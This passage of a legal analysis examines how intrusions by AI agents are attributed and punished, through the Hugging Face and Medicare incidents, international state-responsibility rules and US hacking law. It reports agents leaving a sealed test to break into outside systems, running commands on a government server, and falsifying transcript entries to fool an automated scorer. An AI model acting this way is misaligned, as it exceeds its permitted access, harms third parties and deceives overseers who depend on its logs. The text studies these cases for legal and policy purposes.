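In the Hugging Face case, investigators established thin identity when they traced the runs to OpenAI. They never established thick identity, and there may have been none to find, because the runs lasted a few days at most, passed unfinished work to one another and adopted each other's goals. For most purposes thick identity is unnecessary, because courts deal with people and organisations. The law would need it to punish or reward AI systems directly. It would also help a company shut down one troublesome agent while leaving thousands of harmless ones running.

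Agents can carry digital identifiers that help with thin identity. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes a registry that would identify the responsible party. Its definition of an agent includes an agent's copies of itself and groups of agents acting together, so the registry would need a rule on when a copy or a group gets its own entry. Registration also works best for agents whose owners want to be found. A company can refuse an order from an unregistered agent, but that check does not catch a spy's agent that never requests access.

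### The algorithmic corporation

*How to Count AIs* proposes to solve both problems with a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name.

Thin identity would come from the ownership record, which would link anything the A-corp did to its owners. The argument for thick identity rests on incentives. Suppose an A-corp has £2 million and its AI managers want to build up a freight business. If they share control with an AI system that has other aims, it may spend the money on those instead, so they have reason to admit only systems that share their goals. A-corps whose managers work against each other will tend to fail. Over time, according to the argument, the survivors will be stable units with consistent goals that respond to fines and lawsuits as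 a rational business would. The law would deal with the A-corp, so nobody would have to decide how many copies made up the agent.

The ownership half has the same weaknesses as ordinary company law. People already hide behind chains of shell companies, and a victim who identifies the A-corp responsible can recover almost nothing if it has only £100 in the bank. Lawmakers could require verified owners and compulsory insurance. But if thin identity is the aim, they could impose the same conditions on existing companies that use agents, without creating a new kind of legal person.

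The other half of the proposal rests on a prediction about how AI systems will behave, and the Hugging Face agents give some reason to doubt it. They freely shared discoveries with agents they had just encountered, and some put their own task at risk to run experiments that might help the group. But these agents owned nothing they could protect, and most were copies of one model. A better test would be to give agents their own money and see whether they guard it.

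Adaptation raises a further objection, because if the developer replaces the model that runs an A-corp, its behaviour may change completely while the name, owners and bank account stay the same. Ten years of good conduct would be poor evidence of how the new model would behave. An A-corp would also do little to identify a group such as GTG-1002, which would have no reason to use one honestly. The idea is more promising for lawful commerce, where someone needs to know whom to bill or sue, than for investigating intrusions.

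### Which evidence answers which question

| Question | Best evidence | Who usually holds it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model? | A preserved copy of the exact version; records of which version was in use | The developer, or whoever runs a downloaded model | Later training changes the model before anyone saves a copy |
| Which running copies? | Transcripts with run numbers and times; the victim's logs | The operator; the victim sees only what reached its systems | Copies share credentials; agents alter records |
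| Whose accounts and computers? | Login, payment and server rental records | The developer, cloud companies and banks | Stolen accounts, false names and traffic sent through other people's computers |
| What instructions? | Standing instructions, user requests and messages between agents | The developer and the deployer | Orders come from other agents or from text hidden in a web page |
| What did people know? | Alerts, emails, incident notes and interviews | Their employer | Staff saw a warning without understanding it, or nobody wrote it down |

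Transcripts are the most informative of these records, but an agent may be able to tamper with them. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained falsified entries, which showed one command when the agent had run another. The falsifications they found were small, obvious tests meant to fool an automated scorer rather than human investigators. More careful forgeries would have been harder to detect. Operators should therefore store logs where agents cannot reach them, and investigators should compare those logs with the victim's.

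Ordinary repairs can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt its damaged service on 6 July, it cleared an earlier message board from the working system, though the company says it preserved the old storage.

A preserved model lets investigators run experiments. Suppose they give the original version its original instructions 100 times, and it leaves its assigned task 40 times. They then repeat the test without one sentence about never giving up, and the model leaves its task only twice. That would be good evidence that the sentence contributed to the behaviour, and it would help show what whoever wrote the sentence could have foreseen. A successor model could not provide the same evidence. By 23 July OpenAI had locked the weights of the models in the internal research family, which should prevent accidental loss.

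### When the suspect holds the records

Wijk and colleagues investigated as outsiders with OpenAI's cooperation, but they could not use those weights for such experiments because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model even from its own researchers.

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could study and agreed to seven questions. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers say this took out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

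OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers described the limits of that selection, the company provided an overlapping set of 1,196 from a broader search. To test how complete their collection was, the researchers chose 100 messages at random and looked for the agent behind each one. They concluded that agents in the collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity. This check is useful because it does not rely on the company's word that it has handed over everything.

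The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers analysed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself under investigation. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. A model from another developer would be a better choice. Sending secret transcripts to a competitor would be awkward, but investigators could run a downloaded model on the company's premises. Hugging Face similarly used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, after commercial models refused to process the attack data.

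A company's first account should be treated as provisional, even when it is candid. On 21 July OpenAI described the more capable of its two models as "pre-release", but a week later it said the model was a research prototype never meant for release. OpenAI also said the agents had broken in to obtain the test's solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Fortune (2026) noted that, as of 24 July, neither company had given the exact date of the attack.

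METR has proposed broader investigations. According to The Decoder, these could take weeks or months and would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work. A company can refuse to take part, but it has much less choice when police have a warrant or a court orders disclosure. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that California sued OpenAI over its safeguards on 16 November 2026, and the case could reveal internal records that the researchers never saw. HSF Kramer expects future disputes to depend on records of which safeguards were in place and why. The law firm also advises victims to take particular care to preserve evidence of an agent's activity, because an identifiable operator, unlike an anonymous hacker, may be able to pay.

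None of these powers works well in a hostile country. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. Hugging Face's logs might have contained the name of a server in Shanghai, but no one there would have been required to confirm a match. American officials could not have told from the logs alone whether the company had lost control of a test, an employee had sold access, or an intelligence service had ordered the attack.

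A foreign government can refuse a request for evidence on security grounds, and transcripts it selected from its own files would prove little. Original logs, the preserved model and access for outside examiners would be more persuasive, but even a state that was not responsible may still refuse to open a secret laboratory. Investigators then have to rely on traces left on the victim's systems and on intelligence that their own government may be unwilling to publish.

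### Models that anyone can run

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the developer may have no record of its use. The developer does not know who runs the model, sees none of the requests and cannot close an account. Any transcripts the operator keeps are on the operator's own computers. Investigators can still trace rented servers, payments and stolen credentials, as they would with conventional malware.

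Investigators can identify the model used in an attack and still know little about who used it. In November 2025 Google reported that Russian government hackers had attacked Ukrainian targets with malware that used a language model to write some of its commands. The model was Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the malware accessed it through Hugging Face's online service. An investigator who inferred the attacker's nationality from the model's origin would have blamed the wrong country. Because a company hosted the model, investigators had at least an account to examine, though hackers can use stolen accounts. If the hackers had downloaded Qwen and run it themselves, there would have been no hosting account to examine.

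Open weights help with one part of the investigation, because any laboratory can download the published model and test whether its behavior matches the victim's logs, without asking the developer's permission. The test is less reliable if the operator has fine-tuned the model, because the altered copy may exist only on a computer the investigator has not found.

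## Attributing an agent's act to a state and responding

Once investigators know who ran an agent, the injured government still has to decide whether another state is responsible for the damage. Under international law, a state is responsible for conduct if, and only if, the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. A spy agency's operation can be attributable to a state without breaking any rule of international law, and a private hacker can do great harm abroad that isn't attributable to any state.

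The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the rules on state responsibility in 2001. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law. A responsible state must stop the breach and repair the harm. The injured state does not usually have to prove that anyone intended the harm, so AI agents cause fewer problems here than in criminal law.

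### The rules of attribution

Article 4 treats what a state's organs do in their official capacity as the state's own act. These organs include its ministries, courts, police and armed forces. Article 5 extends this rule to non-government bodies that the law empowers to exercise public authority, such as a company that runs an immigration detention centre.

Under Article 7, the state remains responsible when an organ or such a body exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, provided it is acting in its official capacity. In 1929 an arbitral commission found Mexico responsible for the death of Jean-Baptiste Caire, a French national whom Mexican officers had shot after he refused to give them money. Nobody had ordered the killing, but the officers had used their position to commit it.

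Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) did not attribute the initial attack to Iran, but it did attribute the continuing occupation because Iran's leaders had endorsed it and decided to maintain it.

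### How much control a state must have

Article 8 does not define control, and two international courts have defined it differently. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the ICJ considered American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It held that a state would not necessarily be responsible for the rebels' abuses even if it financed, organised and equipped them, selected their targets and planned their operations as a whole. Nicaragua had to show that the United States had effective control of the specific operations in which the abuses took place, and it could not. The United States was still responsible for its own acts, such as laying mines in Nicaraguan harbours.

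In *Tadić* (1999), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, overall control, to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces were acting for Yugoslavia. If they were, the war was international. An organised armed group met the test if the state equipped or financed it and helped to coordinate or plan its military activity, even if the state did not order each operation. For individuals and loosely organised groups, the tribunal still required specific instructions or later approval.

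In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the ICJ rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in 2007 because it thought the test stretched the connection between a state and other people's conduct almost to breaking point. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) notes that the International Law Commission's commentary on its articles also follows *Nicaragua*, which required effective control. A government lawyer should therefore advise on the basis of effective control.

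In *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, Zigane (2026) argues that overall control would suit AI better. People have less control over weapons that use AI, and the systems are hard to inspect, so it is extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a particular violation by an armed group. It is easier to show that the state helped plan the group's campaign.

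Her point about proof is persuasive when a state arms a rebel army, but less so for a group of AI agents, which may have no stable hierarchy and so might not count as an organised group even under *Tadić*. Agents can also make effective control easier to prove, because their operators usually type orders and a log may survive, whereas a rebel commander may receive orders by word of mouth. Effective control is harder to establish when an official gives a contractor a broad aim and the contractor's agent chooses the operation.

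### One attack, four agents

Suppose an AI agent breaks into the computers of a foreign port in peacetime and stops its cranes for two days. Whether a state is responsible depends mainly on who ran the agent.

**An army's agent that exceeds its orders.** A military cyber unit told the agent to map the port's network without changing anything. The unit is an organ of the state, so its decision to launch the agent is the state's act under Article 4. The state is responsible even though the agent exceeded its instructions, just as it would be if a soldier had done so.

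One technical objection to relying on Article 7 here is that it concerns people who exceed their authority, as Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) points out. In this case the agent went beyond what was authorized, while the officer who launched it obeyed orders. But Article 4 already covers the launch, so the injured state does not need to treat the agent as a disobedient official. The agent's autonomy matters only if the obligation depends on someone's knowledge or purpose. For example, an accidental shutdown is hard to describe as an attempt to coerce the other government.

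**A state contractor's agent.** If a statute gives a contractor public powers, such as authority to carry out cyber operations for the police, Articles 5 and 7 lead to the same result as for the army. Most contractors have no such powers. A company that sells network mapping to a defence ministry provides a service, so the injured state must rely on Article 8.

Article 7 does not extend to people whose conduct is attributable only under Article 8. According to the commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private party does not generally accept the risk that the party will carry them out unlawfully. The state may still be responsible if the unlawful act was incidental to the task or if the state had effective control of the operation. An order to "slow the port down" would probably cover stopping the cranes, but an order to map the network probably would not. A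 state may therefore not be responsible for an act by a contractor's agent even if it would be responsible for the same act by the army's agent, because the contractor's agent may make a choice that falls outside the ministry's instructions.

A private laboratory was testing its agent's hacking ability when the agent left the test and found the port. The laboratory's home state may have subsidised the laboratory, tested its models and bought some of them, but this does not make the laboratory an organ of the state. After *Nicaragua*, even much closer support would not be enough, because the state must have directed or controlled the intrusion itself. Neither state officials nor the laboratory's staff chose the port, so there is no human decision of the kind an injured state would normally try to trace back to a government.

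Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* states that agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state. That is right for this laboratory, but the claim is too broad because it also covers agents used by an army.

**An agent that no one now controls.** Copies of the agent are running on rented and stolen servers in several countries, and whoever launched it can no longer stop it. If an army released the agent, the army's state is still responsible for that decision, much as it would be for a naval mine that broke loose. If a laboratory released it, there may be no state responsible for the attack. If nobody can establish who released it, Articles 4, 5 and 8 cannot be applied.

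Article 11 could still apply if a government found the agent inside the port's network, publicly approved of the shutdown and decided to continue it. Quietly benefiting from the attack would not be enough. A state that hosts some of the agent's servers may have a duty to switch them off once it knows about them. If it breached that duty, it would be responsible for its own inaction, not for the agent's attack.

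### Whether the agent's autonomy changes the law

In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin notes that the commission wrote its articles for human conduct, then looks for the human act that contributed most to a violation. When a soldier uses image recognition as an aid and can also see the target, that act is the soldier's. When an air-defence system fires by itself, the act is the decision to deploy the system and set its limits. Boutin would also look to those who adopted a system that only recommends targets, but does so too fast for the operator to really assess them.

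This account is useful in practice because it gives investigators reason to examine procurement files and deployment orders as well as what the operator saw on screen. Under this account, a state can also breach its obligations before anyone is harmed, for example by buying a targeting system without checking whether it can be used in compliance with humanitarian law.

The Verfassungsblog article criticises Boutin for relying on causation, which the commission did not make a condition of attribution. The criticism has some force, because a state injured by a system that an army fielded should not have to measure how much influence each officer had. But the article is wrong that Boutin absolves states of responsibility for fully autonomous systems. She says that the link to human conduct might become too weak for these systems, and that Article 8 could then attribute the system's conduct directly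 to the state. She dislikes this solution because it treats the machine as an independent agent, which might encourage people to give it legal personality.

Pacholska is more willing to take that step. She would treat a fully autonomous weapon as an agent of the state that fields it and apply the rules for state organs, without making the weapon itself answerable. She argues that this would be fairer to commanders. If responsibility always depends on a commander's wrongful decision, an officer who fielded a properly reviewed and tested weapon could face disciplinary or criminal proceedings because it malfunctioned. She supports the idea with a 1949 advisory opinion in which the ICJ defined an agent of the United Nations broadly, as any person through whom the organisation acts. The court was discussing people, and Pacholska acknowledges that she is proposing new law.

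The legal scholar Jaemin Lee thinks the law cannot settle responsibility until it settles what AI is. According to the Verfassungsblog article, he thinks AI systems may eventually escape human control so far that they warrant legal personality. It would then be hard to hold a creator or owner responsible for acts they neither knew about nor controlled. Lee also suggests that a system to which a state delegates authority might count as an organ or entity of that state.

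Settling an AI agent's legal status does not seem necessary for the cases governments face now, though it would matter if a system owned property and no state had launched it. Courts did not have to decide what a naval mine was before holding a state responsible for laying it. An agent may be a tool or a person, but either way the army that launches it has made a decision. Waiting until its status is settled would also reward the states that field the least controllable systems.

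Malik and colleagues set aside the nature of AI and distinguish three findings, each of which must be proved separately. Technical attribution identifies the state whose system acted. Operational attribution establishes which unit or commander configured and activated it. Command attribution applies the Rome Statute's test of command responsibility to whoever authorised the deployment.

Malik and colleagues apply their framework to NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers, citing reused code and computers also used in an earlier operation. They consider the technical finding resolved, but no public record shows who authorised the malware to spread beyond Ukraine. That gap would matter in a commander's trial but much less in a claim against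 Russia, because any military intelligence unit is an organ of the state under Article 4, whoever signed the order. The framework is useful for sorting evidence, as long as nobody treats all three findings as conditions of state responsibility.

Nayak and colleagues also draft a treaty clause that would make a state responsible for harm an autonomous cyber system causes within the limits of its authorisation, even if no person chose the target. The state could avoid responsibility by proving both that its score for human control was above a set threshold and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. Nayak and colleagues describe the weights behind the score as illustrative. A bigger problem is that the defence would help a state whose agent had exceeded its orders. Under the current rules that state is responsible for launching the agent, so the clause could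 weaken the law on this point.

### War torts

Attributing an attack to a state does not help the victim if the state broke no rule. Pacholska argues that an attack on civilians does not violate the principle of distinction if it results from an honest and reasonable mistake. Other scholars disagree, but the United States, Israel and New Zealand have taken positions that support her. If she is right, an army could mistakenly kill a family with a well-tested drone after taking every feasible precaution, and its state would owe nothing under the law of state responsibility.

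Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, has proposed "war torts" to deal with such harm. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation without convicting anyone of a crime. In 2016 she argued that states should answer for serious violations of humanitarian law by autonomous weapons, because such weapons can do what looks like a war crime without anyone intending it. In 2022 she proposed that states pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the act was lawful. A victim would have to prove the harm and which state caused it, but not that the state broke the law.

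Space law already has a similar rule. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, even if no one proves fault. In 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million without having to identify who was at fault, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million.

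Crootof's proposal would give armies a financial reason to choose predictable systems, and victims would not have to argue about how a model reached its decision. But the proposal faces serious objections. Satellites rarely hit anyone, while a war can produce thousands of claims in places where nobody can safely collect evidence. A rich state might come to treat compensation as the price of using unreliable weapons. Paying for lawful harm could also make it harder to distinguish accidents from violations, although separate procedures would reduce that risk.

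Boutin raises strict liability as a question for states to debate and notes that it would require new rules. States that would not accept a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in November 2026 are unlikely to accept open-ended liability soon. Crootof's proposal for war torts would also not cover the laboratory's agent, because it concerns harm that states cause in armed conflict.

### The Medicare intrusion

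In June 2026 an agent belonging to OpenAI, a private developer, entered a foreign government's computers. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine in an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read both public and non-public files.

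OpenAI later told the Australian authorities that the agent had found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page without a password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that it had read patient records or deleted anything. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent may also have affected three other Australian bodies, though investigators had not confirmed this in September.

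Emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November make the sequence fairly clear. The dates below are Australian, and some reports give the American date, which is a day earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, during a review of past agent runs |
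| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff first see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident, nine days after the email |
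| 24 September | The government makes the intrusion public |

OpenAI told Australia about the incident 29 days after recording it and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company wrote to a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and how OpenAI had reported the incident. The tabled documents show that the Australian agencies were slow too. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had not detected the intrusion.

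A claim that the United States is responsible for the intrusion would fail on the public evidence:

- **Article 4:** OpenAI is a private company and not an organ of the American government.
- **Article 5:** Testing a model on questions about health spending is not an exercise of public authority. Any contract under which OpenAI supplied the government with other services would not change that.
- **Article 7:** This article extends responsibility under Articles 4 and 5, so it does not help if neither applies.
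- **Article 8:** Nothing published suggests that American officials ordered the test or controlled it, let alone the intrusion.
- **Article 11:** The United States has not adopted the agent's conduct as its own. Silence, or a refusal to punish OpenAI, would not amount to adoption.

### Whether the United States failed to prevent it

Australia could instead argue that the United States breached a duty of its own. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the ICJ could not establish who had laid the mines that damaged two British warships in Albanian waters. It still held Albania responsible, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned approaching ships. The court said that every state has an obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

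A state meets its duty of due diligence if it takes reasonable steps to prevent harm, even if those steps fail. What is reasonable depends on what the state knew, what it could do and how serious the harm was likely to be.

States disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. A UN expert group agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but it called this a voluntary norm. Britain and Israel have said that practice has not yet made it a binding rule. Australia has said that a state that knows of such an act and can stop it should take reasonable steps to do so. Just Security's article says only that international law "arguably" requires care over AI agents.

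Even on Australia's reading, the timing weakens the claim. The intrusion lasted about an hour at most, and OpenAI did not record it until August. The American government could not have stopped an intrusion it did not know about. The comparison with Albania's failure to warn would be much closer if officials had learned of the intrusion in August and stayed silent, but the tabled correspondence does not suggest that they did.

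Australia could also argue that the United States had a duty to regulate OpenAI's tests before any particular intrusion took place. The Verfassungsblog article suggests that a state would at least have to show that it had some domestic regulation. It also identifies two weaknesses in this argument. A state can plead that it did its best with technology whose behaviour nobody could foresee. The traditional rule on cross-border harm also concerns physical consequences, and an agent that read some files and left a small one behind caused none.

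A state's claim that it could not have foreseen an AI agent's act gets weaker with each incident. In June, the American government could say that it had little warning of test agents breaking into foreign systems. After the intrusions at Hugging Face and Medicare, that claim would be much harder to make. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, similarly argues that when states use their own AI tools, known failures should count as foreseeable consequences. For private tools, the state's duty would be to supervise the companies, so a government that relied on voluntary promises would need some evidence that companies were keeping them.

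### Whether the agent breached Australia's sovereignty

The legal obligation to respect sovereignty binds states. A private company's agent that intrudes into a government computer breaches it only if the agent's conduct is attributable to a state, though politicians may describe any such intrusion as a breach of sovereignty. Australia can still treat the intrusion as a possible crime under its own law.

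If an American intelligence agency had run the same agent, the answer would depend on whose view of the law prevailed. France treats a cyberattack by another state on French systems as a breach of its sovereignty. Britain does not accept that sovereignty creates a separate rule against cyber intrusions, and instead asks whether the other state coerced it or used force. Many lawyers take a middle position and look for damage, loss of function or interference with the work of government.

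The Medicare agent did not interrupt the portal or corrupt its statistics, so on the middle view there was probably no breach. On the French view there might have been one, because the agent ran its own instructions on a government server. Under the British approach there was none, because nobody tried to force Australia to do anything. An American agency would no doubt have compared the intrusion to spying, which is not in itself a violation of international law.

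### Lawful responses

Governments have several ways to respond, but some depend on proving that another state is responsible.

| Response | What it allows | Does it need a responsible state? |
|---|---|---|
| Protest and retorsion | Complaints, and unfriendly acts that are lawful anyway | No |
| Countermeasures | Breaking an obligation to another state so that it stops its own breach | Yes |
| Necessity | Breaking an obligation to avert a grave and imminent danger | No |
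| Self-defence | Force against an armed attack | Disputed |

Australia has mostly responded by protesting and using its own law. It could also stop buying OpenAI's products or require the company to report incidents as a condition of doing business there, subject to its trade commitments. ITPro reports that the Australian government's taskforce would consider whether anyone had committed an offence and whether existing law was adequate. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. These steps are modest, but they would stand even if a claim about the United States were later disproved.

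**Countermeasures.** Suppose the army's agent keeps stopping the port's cranes. The port's government could suspend landing rights that a treaty gives the army's airlines, or disrupt the servers that run the agent. Before doing so, it must normally demand that the attacks stop and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect itself. The measures must be proportionate, not involve force, and end when the other state complies. If the government has blamed the wrong state, its measures are unlawful, even if the mistake was reasonable. An agent that routes its traffic through other people's computers makes such mistakes more likely.

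If a private agent caused the damage and its home state failed to stop it, the injured state could take countermeasures only in response to that failure. Blocking the servers might be proportionate, but suspending a whole trade agreement probably would not be.

Zigane suggests that when a state's use of AI violates humanitarian law, states it did not injure may also respond, for example by suspending arms transfers or restricting access to digital infrastructure. She relies on Article 54, which refers to "lawful measures" but leaves open whether those states may also break obligations they owe to the violator. Governments can usually refuse to sell weapons without relying on that article.

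**Necessity** is the most useful defence for a state acting against an agent that nobody controls, because the state does not have to blame anyone. Under Article 25, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The state must not seriously harm another state's essential interest, and it cannot use the defence if it contributed to the danger. The commission's commentary gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck in international waters to burn the oil before it reached the coast.

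Suppose copies of the runaway agent are about to shut down a national power grid from a data centre abroad, and the government there does not respond when contacted. Remotely disabling those copies might be lawful, but not if the grid operator could disconnect the affected machines in time, or if doing so would cause a hospital that relies on the same data centre to fail. The Medicare intrusion fell far short of this standard because it was over long before Australia knew about it.

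**Self-defence.** Force in self-defence requires an armed attack. Following *Nicaragua*, lawyers judge whether an act qualifies by its scale and effects. Marques notes that Australia, Estonia, France and the United States ask whether a cyber operation's effects resemble those of conventional force, such as deaths or physical destruction. An agent that opened a dam and drowned villagers could meet that standard. One that stopped a port's cranes for two days probably could not, and one that read Medicare's files certainly could not.

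Marques also argues that the attacker's intention should matter less than the effects. The ICJ has not gone quite that far. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), it gave weight to the lack of evidence that Iran had aimed its attacks at American ships. A state whose agent caused a disaster by mistake could cite that case, but would still owe reparation if it had breached an obligation.

Lawyers also disagree about whether a state may use force in self-defence when no other state carried out the attack. The United States and Australia accept that it may, if the state from whose territory the attack comes is unwilling or unable to stop it. The ICJ has been more cautious. The argument for allowing force developed around terrorist groups, which have members and bases. It is much weaker for a runaway agent, because bombing one data centre would violate another state's territory and might leave copies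 running elsewhere. Force that cannot stop the attack does not meet the necessity requirement for lawful self-defence.

### What the US–China channel could add

Axios reported that in September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The channel could let each government question the other before retaliating, but it cannot settle who is responsible.

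In a useful precedent from 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. In a similar message about an AI agent, a state could identify the affected systems, say whether it had lost control, and ask the other side to shut down particular servers. Details such as server addresses and the times of the agent's actions would help the recipient check part of the account against its own logs.

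A message of this kind would also have legal effects. If Beijing told Washington that an agent on American servers was attacking a Chinese power grid, Washington could no longer claim ignorance, and knowledge is central to the duty of due diligence. The message could also serve as the demand normally required before countermeasures. If Washington shut the agent down within an hour, countermeasures would have little left to achieve, and Beijing would find it harder to plead necessity.

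A government that reported the escape of a secret military agent would reveal that the agent existed, and the government receiving the report might suspect a cover story. The two sides could make reporting easier by agreeing that notice is not an admission of responsibility. The recipient's suspicion would be harder to overcome, because a state that planned an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. Prompt help in stopping the agent would be better evidence of good faith than the message.

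The channel also needs people who can read a message at any hour and have the authority to act on it. OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unread for almost 36 hours and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The channel would also depend on companies reporting incidents quickly. If an American laboratory took 29 days to report an intrusion into a Chinese network, as OpenAI did with Medicare, Beijing might find the agent first and ask Washington about an incident American officials didn't know about.

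## Holding companies and individuals liable

When no foreign state is responsible for an AI agent's intrusion, prosecutors can still seek fines or prison sentences in the ordinary courts, and the injured government or company can sue for compensation. Both must pursue people or companies, because an agent has no money and cannot go to prison. Prosecutors have the harder task, since most hacking offences require proof that a person meant to break in.

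### The American hacking offences

The main American law on computer intrusion is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (18 U.S.C. § 1030). Four of its offences come closest to covering an intrusion that no human ordered.

| Provision | What the defendant did | Mental element | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond it | Intended the access | Obtained information |
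| (a)(5)(A) | Sent a program, code or command | Knew of the sending and intended the damage | Damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accessed a computer without authorisation | Intended the access and was reckless about damage | Damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessed a computer without authorisation | Intended the access | Damage and loss |

Suppose a developer tells an agent to break into a practice server inside a sealed test network. The agent gets out, logs in to a hospital's computers with stolen credentials, copies a file and deletes part of a log.

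Access is fairly easy to show. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or part of one, as National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains. The agent entered the hospital's system from machines that the developer ran. It also clearly lacked authorisation, because the hospital had agreed to nothing. Lack of authorisation would be less clear if the agent had only read public web pages. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 2022 that collecting data from such pages probably does not break this law.

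Damage means harm to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so deleting part of the log would count but copying the file would not. Loss is broader and includes the reasonable cost of investigating the intrusion and restoring the system.

### Why intent is the weak point

Criminal law can transfer intent from one victim to another, so a gunman who aims at one man and kills a bystander is still guilty of murder. The developer in this example had no unlawful intent to transfer, because it intended to intrude only into its own practice server, which it had every right to enter.

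The agent may seem to have had an intention, especially if its written reasoning included, as in the Hugging Face case, a statement that the intrusion was outside its task. But Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, doubts that prosecutors could attribute an agent's intention to the company, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?*. An American company is criminally liable when an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. That rule passes the employee's guilt on to the company, so it doesn't fit software, which can't be guilty.

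In a Stanford white paper summarised in Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, Daniel Gervais and John Nay reply that courts have never been able to observe a defendant's intent directly. Courts infer it from conduct, and they attribute it even to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional based on its initiative, its persistence towards a goal, how far it encouraged people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where it operates. They would then attribute that conduct to the people or companies responsible. This could work in a contract dispute, where what the other side reasonably understood matters more than what anyone privately thought. It is less convincing as a basis for a criminal conviction, because an agent's initiative in departing from its instructions is weak evidence of what its developer wanted.

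In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest that a company might be reckless under (a)(5)(B) if it disabled a capable model's safeguards, told it to exploit software flaws and left it with some connection to the internet. Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor, also thinks the Justice Department has statutes it could use against reckless testing. But (a)(5)(B) applies recklessness only to the damage and still requires intentional access.

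The two precedents Cohen and colleagues cite do not fill this gap. Robert Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, though not to crash them. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a civil case, the carmaker meant to send the software update that allegedly damaged its customers' cars. In the hospital example, no human chose the computer the agent entered.

A prosecutor's best answer is that the law has traditionally treated people as intending a result when they know it is practically certain. If a company had seen AI systems escape during fifty similar tests and started another without changing anything, a jury might find that it knew the AI would reach an outside system. One or two earlier escapes would hardly be enough to show that knowledge.

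Even if Congress extended the recklessness standard to the access itself, prosecutors would normally have to prove that someone knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregarded it. Failing to notice the risk is only negligence. For example, whether OpenAI's on-call team was reckless to let its hacking test continue in June would depend on what the team understood about the danger to outsiders.

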